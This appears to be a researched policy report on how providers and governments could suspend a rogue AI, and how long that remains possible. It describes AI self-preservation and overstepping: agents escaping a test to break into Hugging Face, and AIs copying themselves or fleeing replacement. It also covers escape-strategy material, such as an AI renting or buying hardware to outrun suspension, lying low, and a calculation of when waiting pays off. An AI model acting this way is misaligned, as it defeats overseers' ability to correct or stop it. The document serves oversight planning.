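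An industry proposal would deal more directly with AI incidents. In August 2026 Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations, published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected, and develop common rules for detecting similar behaviour. No single company would control the findings. SAFE's stated purpose is learning rather than enforcement. Even if members adopt the plan, a cloud company that finds a rogue AI will still need another way to get the AI's card issuer and other hosts to act within hours.

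## Who can lawfully order an emergency suspension

A cloud company that finds a rogue AI among its customers can cut it off without anyone's permission. To make several companies do the same, a government needs legal power over each of them. Most existing powers cover only some of the companies an AI would depend on, or were written on the assumption that a person is behind the account.

### What providers can do under their own terms

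AWS's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer, if the customer's use poses a security risk, may be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. Parler lost in court because of such a clause. An AI that signed up under an invented name would probably give AWS grounds to suspend its account from the start, even if it paid its bills and attacked nobody.

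A mistaken suspension usually costs the provider little. AWS's agreement excludes lost profits and limits its liability for a service to what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months. A customer paying $23,000 a month for servers could therefore recover at most about $276,000, even if the suspension ruined its business. But German law doesn't let a company exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, and an Icelandic court made Valitor resume a service it had no contractual right to stop.

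American law also protects online services from damages when they restrict objectionable material in good faith. It's unclear whether a program running privately on a rented server counts as such material. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons when suspending them for illegal content or a breach of terms. A host can give its reasons at the time of the suspension, but a detailed explanation might tell the AI how the host found it.

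The earlier rule for suspending uncertain accounts includes all the harm from suspending an account and all the harm from leaving it running, but a provider bears only a small part of either. Google had no contract with Railway's users, and it probably wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage if it left a rogue AI running. A provider that considers only its own losses could therefore suspend too readily or too slowly, which is one argument for letting somebody else give the order.

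### Powers that governments already have

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Who decides | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | National emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Everyone under US jurisdiction | President, usually through the Treasury | On announcement | Many sanctions, including those on Garantex |
| US export controls | Risk from supplying technology to foreigners | The supplier that receives the order | Commerce Department | On receipt of a letter | Anthropic's models, 2026 |
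| US restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm, and a good legal claim | Defendants and those who help them; sometimes other companies | Federal judge | Hours or days | Botnets since 2010 |
| US seizure warrant | Probable cause to link property to a crime | Whoever holds the property | Federal judge | Hours or days | Booters' domain names, among many others |
| US communications-emergency statute | For wired networks, war or the threat of war | Operators of communications facilities | President | After a proclamation | Never against the internet |
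| EU AI Act | Serious concern about a systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission | No fixed time | No known order to withdraw a model |
| EU Digital Services Act, ordinary orders | Illegal content | Online intermediaries, including hosts | National courts and authorities | Without undue delay | Routine |
| EU Digital Services Act, crisis provisions | Serious threat to public security or health | Very large platforms and search engines | Commission, on a recommendation from national regulators | No fixed time | No known use |
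| EU sanctions | Foreign-policy decision | Everyone under EU jurisdiction | All member governments | Days at the fastest | Russian broadcasters, 2022 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Breach by a regulated online service | Payment and advertising companies, internet providers, app stores | Court, at Ofcom's request | Interim orders for urgent cases | No order reported by early 2026 |
| UK account freezing order | Suspicion that money comes from crime or will pay for it | Banks and payment companies | Magistrates' court | Possibly the same day | Routine |
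| UK emergency regulations | Urgent threat of serious damage | Potentially anyone in the country | Ministers; Parliament must approve within seven days | Immediate | Never |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Major public security incident | Networks in a chosen region | State Council | Immediate | Xinjiang's shutdown of 2009 came before the law |
| India's blocking power | Threat to security or public order, among others | Intermediaries, including hosts and payment sites | Senior official, with committee review within 48 hours | Hours | TikTok and 58 other apps, 2020 |
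| India's telecoms suspension power | Public emergency or public safety | Telecoms operators | National or state home secretary | Hours | Dozens of times a year |

**United States.** The emergency economic law grants broad powers, but only where there is a foreign interest. The sanctions programme for cyberattacks covers individuals and entities. An AI acting alone is probably neither, but a foreign host that knowingly served it could be sanctioned. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the emergency law to forbid American companies to host TikTok, but federal judges blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because the law exempts information and personal communications.

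The US government has already used export controls to cut off access to AI models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, it ordered Anthropic in 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos and Fable, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate American users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning. The order was meant to keep hackers from using Mythos to find security flaws, not to stop a rogue AI. A similar order could quickly stop agents that depend on a developer's servers, but it wouldn't stop a copy of the weights running on a server rented elsewhere.

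Courts have more experience with targets that hide. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order that cut off 277 domain names used by the Waledac botnet. Microsoft had sued 27 unnamed people, so it didn't need to know who ran the botnet. A judge can issue such an order for up to 14 days at first without hearing the other side. If nobody had controlled the accounts, though, Microsoft would have had no one to sue.

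A seizure warrant avoids that problem because it applies to property. Prosecutors still have to connect the property with a crime, which would be easier if a human helper had lied to a host, because criminal law generally punishes people. If an AI had copied itself to hijacked servers, the FBI might also be able to remove the copies remotely. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in many districts, and in 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American mail servers.

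Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a general shutdown power. The president can close radio stations in any national emergency, but can close wired facilities only during a war or the threat of one. Data centres connect by wire, and a rogue AI from an American laboratory might not amount to a threat of war. It's also unsettled whether a data centre is a communications facility.

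**European Union.** Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally evaluate the model first and may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, so the process is slow for an emergency. The power also applies only to the model's provider, which can withdraw the model from its customers but can't recall a copy that has left its control.

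The Digital Services Act covers hosting companies, but its ordinary orders concern illegal content, and a rogue AI's server might hold none. Its crisis provisions apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, so they wouldn't cover a company's server rental business. Sanctions can apply more widely. Five days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU governments agreed to ban the broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and the ban bound internet providers as well as television companies. But every government had to agree, and the ban applied only to broadcasters it named.

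**United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act gives courts an unusual power to order payment companies to stop serving a website. The Act applies only to regulated services, mainly search engines and sites where users share content, so an AI that privately rents a server would fall outside it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included court orders lasting up to 12 months to suspend IP addresses and domain names used for serious crime. Suspending the server's IP address would cut the AI's connections without the host having to act.

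Britain's strongest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary laws in an emergency. They could probably use these laws to order a data centre to disconnect a customer. British export controls may also cover AI, according to Mondaq, but the government designed them mainly to keep technology from leaving the country. Mondaq also reports that an MP has proposed an amendment to forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control.

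Chinese authorities can act without a court. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve restrictions on a region's networks, and regulators can order a public AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct serious problems. India's blocking law explicitly covers web hosts and online payment sites, which is useful against an AI. But the law lets the government block the public's access to information, and a program can keep running on a server that the public can't reach.

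### The bills and guidance of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face led members of Congress to propose a more direct power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop running a model, cut off particular accounts or shut the model down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives the government no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself.

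The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which would not require deaths or large losses. The definition includes cases where an AI sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues goals that nobody intended, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage.

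A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

The bill applies to a company only if it operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It therefore doesn't cover payment companies, registrars or ordinary hosts. It might cover a large cloud company as a seller of such a model, but not for renting a server to somebody who ran a copy.

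This is a serious gap if a copy of an AI has escaped the developer's machines, because Homeland Security could order the developer to stop every copy on those machines and the escaped copy would keep running. The reporting deadline is also loose. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and an AI that could change hosts in 24 hours might move 15 times in that time.

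The thresholds may also exclude the newest models, which are likely to be the most capable. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released this year isn't covered because it earned nothing last year. The secretary could fix this fairly easily by changing the definitions by rule.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents began inside a test of an unreleased model. But it describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's servers. A court could reasonably decide either way, and that uncertainty is a weakness in an emergency power.

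As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Democrats will control both chambers, but their AI policy is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

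A simpler Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul blocked it. Paul objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

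A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could stop a dangerous training run before an AI escaped. As WLRN describes it, this power, like those in the other two bills, applies to AI developers, so it wouldn't help against an AI already renting servers from someone else.

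On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include preparing shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of controls or monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Such a policy should cover cases like OpenAI's September run, which continued after the automatic stop failed.

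The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes an agent acting on an attacker's hidden instructions. A hosting company that saw only the agent's traffic couldn't tell a control incident from such an attack, and would want to stop both.

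The guidance also does not tell outside companies what to do. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. His company has an interest in selling help to such victims, but he is right that they may be the first to need a plan.

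### Servers in three countries and payments through a fourth

Suppose a rogue AI rents one server each in the United States, Germany and India, and pays for all three through a British payment company. Its developer has found all four accounts and has good evidence against them. OpenAI had less than this when it discovered the break-in in July.

| Account | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week |
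|---|---|---|---|
| US server | The host can suspend it | A federal judge could issue a restraining order or warrant, if the evidence is ready | The Treasury might sanction a foreign company that helps the AI |
| German server | The host can suspend it; police might seize it to avert an immediate danger | A court could order the host to disconnect it | A judge could review a police seizure |
| Indian server | The host can suspend it; an official might order an interim block on public access | The home secretary could suspend local telecoms | Committees would review the government's orders |
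| British payment account | The company can refuse further payments | A magistrates' court could freeze the money | Parliament would have to approve any emergency regulations |

If all four companies believe the developer, they can finish the cutoff within an hour without a government order. If a host refused, the German police might be almost as fast. German police laws let officers seize an object to avert an immediate danger without first identifying an offender, so they may suit a rogue AI better than most criminal laws do. The police would still have to conclude that a running program was such a danger, and perhaps later convince a judge.

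The British company could also delay payments by reporting a suspicion that the money comes from crime. If it asks the National Crime Agency for permission to make a transfer, it can't go ahead until the agency agrees or seven working days pass. But the company might have no reason to suspect an AI that earned its money by writing software for satisfied customers.

The Indian host might refuse, perhaps because it doubts evidence from a customer's foreign competitor. An American judge's order wouldn't bind it. An Indian block on public access wouldn't stop the AI from making outgoing connections, and a telecoms suspension would cut off the whole neighbourhood. The American authorities could ask India for formal legal assistance, but such requests often take months.

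The Indian copy could then use its remaining money to start new copies elsewhere. If each move took 24 hours, it could have replaced the American and German servers several times by the end of the week, so the speed of the American court would have mattered very little. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Fox News in November that no single kill switch would be enough and that systems outside American jurisdiction would be considerably harder to control, according to Al-Ahed News' *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Shutdown Systems Cannot Eliminate Cybersecurity Threats*.

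### Speed against due process

The first argument for broader powers is speed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A government that has to look for a suitable law during the emergency will lose hours even if it finds one. An order could also reassure a company that believes the warning but fears a lawsuit, and it could bind a host that doesn't care.

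In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), one opponent, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and to stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is weaker for an order to a single host, which needs far less preparation than an order to shut down a model with millions of users, but stronger if officials don't know where the AI is, because legal powers don't give them its location.

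Mistakes could do a lot of damage. The order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses' work could stop overnight if a model suddenly disappeared, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's advice to look for the least disruptive intervention that would be effective is a good answer, but officials would need to know which businesses depend on a service before cutting it, and few governments have a list of them.

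India's experience shows how emergency powers can expand. The government cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. The Supreme Court's review was useful but took five months, during which people were offline. In January 2020, the court ruled that the government couldn't suspend access indefinitely and had to publish its orders, but high-speed mobile service didn't return to the whole territory until February 2021. A government with the power to disconnect rogue AIs might similarly be tempted to call a political opponent's software dangerous, and could say the evidence was too sensitive to publish.

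A narrower power would avoid much of this danger. A government could let a designated official order any host or payment company to pause one identified account for 48 hours, without deleting its data, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The state could compensate customers whose accounts it paused by mistake. The pause would give other providers time to check their own records, but an innocent small business would lose two days of service. Officials would need a different approach for an account as large as Railway's.

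Even this power would end at the border, but one way around that is to build the control into the hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could then stop a server without the host's cooperation. This would work against the unwilling Indian host in the example if the host's chips had the mechanism and the AI couldn't defeat it. It would also give the issuer power over every other customer with such chips, in any country.

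*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which discusses similar controls, concedes that they would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. It argues that if governments waited until dangerous systems had spread, they would need far more invasive measures, which might still fail. This is a good argument for preparing narrow powers early, but a less convincing one for a worldwide off switch, because a government that misused the switch might be as hard to stop as the AI.

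## How long an AI would remain dependent

Suspending an account can hinder a rogue AI only while it still needs that account. The AI would probably become less dependent gradually, by replacing suppliers that can cut it off within minutes with ones that can't act as quickly or don't know it is their customer.

### From borrowed accounts to its own industry

An escaped AI would probably start by using accounts in other people's names, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It could then rent compute from many providers, buy hardware through companies or human helpers, and finally take control of the power, repairs and chip production that keep the hardware running.

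| What the AI relies on | Suspensions that still work | What it newly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in other people's names | The provider or the account's owner can end access alone | An owner who notices nothing, or a helper who stays loyal |
| Rented compute at many providers | A simultaneous cutoff, or a block on the money that pays the rent | Steady income, several identities and hosts that accept them |
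| Hardware owned through companies or helpers | Loss of electricity, internet access or premises; payment blocks, but slowly | A building, a large power connection, spare parts and people on site |
| Its own power, repair and chip supply | None by a commercial supplier | Mines, factories, and robots or obedient workers |

An AI could skip some of these steps or have copies at several of them at once. Closing all its cloud accounts would not stop it if one copy was already running on a server in somebody's workshop, so defenders have to base their response on its most independent copy.

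An AI that buys its own hardware no longer depends on cloud companies, but it still needs an electricity supplier. A cloud company can drop a customer under its own terms, whereas an electricity company usually has a duty to serve anyone who pays. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded that American officials could not lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity quickly either. But the servers have to be in a building somewhere, and police with a warrant can seize them. The AI could send its weights to another country in hours, but it would have to leave the servers behind.

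### What it would cost to own the machines

The estimate below uses the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, which is about as large as the biggest open-weight models and needs two servers with eight H100 chips each. It assumes that a server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, cooling adds 30% to the power, electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and one processor in 20 fails each year. These are round numbers, and the server price in particular could be wrong by half.

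The cost of running a thousand copies of an AI depends on whether a "copy" means a separate set of weights or an agent that shares weights with others. One set of weights can serve many agents at once, as it does when a chatbot answers many users. Two servers together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 1,000. If each agent needs 5 gigabytes for the text it is working on, about 50 agents can share the rest.

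| | One copy | 1,000 separate copies | 1,000 agents sharing 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16 | 16,000 | 320 |
| Price of the servers | $600,000 | $600 million | $12 million |
| Power | 26 kilowatts | 26 megawatts | 520 kilowatts |
| Electricity per year | $27,000 | $27 million | $550,000 |
| Failed processors per year | About one | 800 | 16 |

These figures leave out buildings, network equipment and staff. Newer chips with more memory could hold the model in one server, at a higher price. The model could also run very slowly on a much cheaper machine with a lot of ordinary memory, which might be enough for a copy that only has to keep running.

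A single copy uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes, so a small business with a good power connection could house it without attracting attention. A thousand separate copies would need either a thousand such businesses, each with someone who can get into the building, or a data centre. The data centre's power connection can take years to arrange, and a failed processor would need replacing about twice a day.

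Renting the same 16 processors costs about $23,000 a month, so buying them would take more than two years to pay for itself. An AI would therefore rent if it wanted to grow quickly, but buy if it feared suspension.

The AI could also buy servers gradually. The Wangs' network of North Korean workers earned about $1.3 million a year, enough to buy one copy's servers in under six months. If every copy earned that much and spent it all on more servers, one copy would become a thousand in about four and a half years. At half the income, this would take nine years. It would probably take longer in practice, because the copies would compete with each other for work as their number grew, and their helpers would want to be paid.

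### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has forecast when AI could stop depending on humans. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. Writing in early 2026, she thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

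Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, expects AI to need humans for far longer. In a debate with her, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance that this dependence ends within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never ends.

Lee's main argument is that machines spread slowly in the physical world. Six years before the debate, he wrote that delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good humanoid prototype and the hundred million or more cheap, repairable robots that could replace people. A robot that had to return to the factory every week for a worn elbow motor would be of little use, and today's robots also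 have poor hands.

He also stresses tacit knowledge, the things workers know but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that AI companies are improving the software quickly. An AI could learn factory workers' tacit knowledge by training on their tasks or by trial and error. Chip factories can't keep up with demand, so whoever automates them stands to make a lot of money. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems have the necessary skills.

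A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the process into milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when the industry could still produce some output without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Automating chip and power production would then mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots.

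Lee's examples are a good reason to doubt that last step, since deploying and building are what took Starship so long. Cotra's reply about profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the mines and telephone poles that the factories also depend on. She also argues that, even without robots, very intelligent systems might develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Nobody can reliably predict when that would happen, and Lee thinks it might take decades.

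### Dependence without leverage

Even on Cotra's forecast, AI would probably depend on human industry for several more years. That dependence wouldn't necessarily let anyone stop a particular AI. The operators of a quartz mine that supplies everybody's chips can't cut off only the chips that end up in a rogue AI's server. Power station workers would keep the AI running without knowing it exists.

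Cutting off an AI's supply of new chips would work slowly. If one processor in 20 failed each year and the AI could replace none of them, it would still have about 60% of its processors after ten years. Cutting its electricity would stop it at once, but only if somebody knew which building to disconnect.

The number of people an AI needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track this number as it falls, because an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds could rely on people who were coerced or willing to help. Lee doubts the number can fall that far while mines and cables are spread across the world. But he accepts that an AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up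 with it.

An AI that could coerce its suppliers would also escape suspension without being self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did important physical work. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a summary of an interview, she expects AI systems to be better than the top human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks these systems could use human labour to build robots.

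The period in which suspension works could therefore be much shorter than either forecast. It ends when the AI has enough hardware running in places where nobody can or will disconnect it, which could mean a few servers in a workshop if its only goal is to survive. METR made a similar point in 2024 about copies spread over many small clusters. An AI trying to train a more capable successor would need far more machines and would stay dependent longer.

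### A scenario with a million rogue AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined race to superintelligence led by a company called OpenBrain. A variant by Ånestrand (2025), *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, branches off in mid-2026, when somebody releases an open-weight model that can replicate itself over the cloud. The number of rogue instances reaches about 100,000 by November, a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

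About 70% of the early rogue AIs earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Many still follow instructions from the people who released them, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any longer. His totals therefore include many AIs that people released deliberately.

Governments in the scenario can't remove all the rogue AIs without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they pursue the most harmful ones first. Later they require thorough identity checks for cloud customers. Cloud companies oppose the checks because they earn a lot from rogue customers, and the AIs get past the checks by hacking or with human help.

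In one episode, a cloud company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run an extremely large model, and realises that the customer may be a very capable AI. The company could report the accounts, but it expects the authorities to confiscate the AI without compensation. Instead, the company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them. A provider that can suspend an AI can also steal it, so a reward for reporting one might be a sensible part of any warning system.

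The first date in the scenario has already passed without a well-documented case of an agent paying for its own hosting. A few could have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 would be hard to miss. The costs also seem hard to cover. If a million instances each rented 16 processors, each instance would have to earn about $280,000 a year to cover the rent. If 50 agents shared each set of weights, each agent would need only about $5,600, but every suspension would then stop 50 agents.

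The scenario's most capable AI, Agent-4, escapes in October 2027 because it learns that OpenBrain will replace it with a safer model. Ånestrand wrote the post *What if Agent-4 breaks out* while planning the story. It compares four other scenarios of AI escape, and in two of them the AI leaves unnoticed. He leaned towards having Agent-4 lie low to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI processors. These plot choices show that fear of a cutoff could affect an AI's behaviour even if nobody carries one out, but they aren't evidence of what an AI would do.

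### What officials asked for in RAND's exercise

RAND ran its exercise on rogue agents four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior security advisers for two hours. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled most of the rest.

In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives were unknown, were spreading through the world's computers and had started to take over factories.

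Attribution dominated the discussion because the best response depended on the attacker, and the president could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its cooperation. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war, which might require the United States to move forces towards the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and China's rapid help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI.

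Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Selective suspension has the same advantage, because a cloud company can close an account being used to attack a water system without knowing whether a spy or an AI opened it.

They also asked which systems they could switch off individually, which infrastructure to disconnect first and how a shutdown would affect the economy. They thought the government had little ability to carry out a shutdown and would need the companies that build and run the systems. Their other requests included experts who could quickly analyse an AI model, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to China prepared in advance. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised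 the telephones and networks they would use to coordinate their response.

The exercise is better evidence about what officials would want to know than about what would work. The scenario also began after the agents had spread widely, so it skipped the period when suspending services would be most useful. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

### What is left if suspension fails

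*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world, threatened humanity and could survive without human maintainers. The three options it covers are electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI programs that attack the rogue one.

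A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding would still reduce the field inside it tenfold. The explosions could also wreck the power grid that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate.

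Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet:

| Method | What the US government would have to control | Why the AI might keep its connections |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that guide traffic between networks | Nearly all the large backbone operators, most of them probably foreign | It could find routes through smaller or private networks |
| Disable the domain name system | The 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them in the US | It could use numerical addresses or stored records |
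| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Satellites, private cables and links within countries would remain |

Disabling the domain name system seems to him the most practical method, but most ordinary lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers store the records. He suspects that the loss would hardly hinder a clever AI, since domain names exist for people's convenience. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but not stop it. All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to organise the search.

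An internet shutdown would also affect rogue AIs unequally. An agent that depends on a developer's model would stop, and one that rents computing power would soon be unable to pay for it. A copy on its own hardware would lose its income and its contact with other copies, but it could keep running. The people looking for it would also lose income and contact with one another.

Vermeer considers programs that attack the rogue AI more promising, though still speculative. One kind would copy itself onto machines the AI uses and waste their processing power. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. This second kind could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever processors it could find. But the program might need so much independence to succeed that its makers would lose control of it too.

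Vermeer chose a very hard case and left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better whenever defenders can identify specific targets. His analysis supports suspending services early, while there are still accounts to close, because every option he found for later is either unreliable or hugely destructive. He also thinks that planning with other countries beforehand could allow coordinated local responses, which a government acting alone in a crisis would not have.

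### An AI that waits

An AI that knows others can cut it off has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad aims cooperates because resistance would fail, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what its aims are. It might wait inside its developer's data centre, or escape undetected and pay its bills like a normal customer while it buys servers. Either way, the period in which others could cut it off might end without anyone having noticed it.

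Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developer may retrain or replace it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that could in principle continue its plans through a successor it designs. But it would first have to make sure the successor shared its goals, which is the same alignment problem human developers face. If it judged this too risky, it might flee.

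A small calculation shows how suspension affects the choice. Let E be the AI's chance of success if it acts early, L its chance if it waits until nobody can suspend it, and r the chance that its developer replaces or corrects it in the meantime. Waiting is better for the AI if

(1 − r) × L > E.

Suppose L and r are both 80%. Waiting then gives the AI a 16% chance of success. If acting early would succeed 20% of the time, the AI acts early, and defenders usually catch it. If providers improve suspension so much that an early attempt would succeed only 5% of the time, the AI waits instead, and its chance of success falls only to 16%. Defenders also lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them.

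A developer can recover most of the benefit by raising r, its chance of finding and correcting the AI's aims. If r were 95%, waiting would succeed only 4% of the time, so the AI would again do better to act early, which would succeed 5% of the time. Fast suspension is therefore much more useful to a developer that also inspects its models closely and replaces the ones it distrusts, provided the replacements don't have the same hidden aims.

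If the threat of suspension or replacement pushes AIs to act early, investigators should find clumsy escape attempts by fairly weak models, and more of them when a model learns that its developer is about to retire it. If AIs wait instead, there should be few attempts by weak models and then a sudden one by a strong model. A year with few or no attempts wouldn't show whether AIs were waiting or had no wish to escape.

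Researchers could use simulations to test whether an agent waits until it cannot be cut off or acts early under pressure. They could give the same agent a chance to copy itself to an outside machine, and vary two facts in the documents it reads: whether the machine's owner can close its account, and whether its developer will replace it next week. If the agent copied itself more often when nobody could close the account, that would suggest it had been waiting, while more copying before a replacement would suggest that pressure makes it act early. An agent that can wait might also recognise the test, so researchers would want to examine its reasoning and internal workings as well as its actions.

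The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed little patience, but they weren't trying to survive. A careful AI would also be missing from any list of agents that investigators have caught.

Evidence of a patient AI outside its developer's control might have to come from its purchases. Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency. The first could be buying servers and a large power connection through a company with no obvious business. Cryptocurrency miners and small AI firms can look much like such a company on paper, so an inspector might have to visit the building and ask who decides what the machines do.
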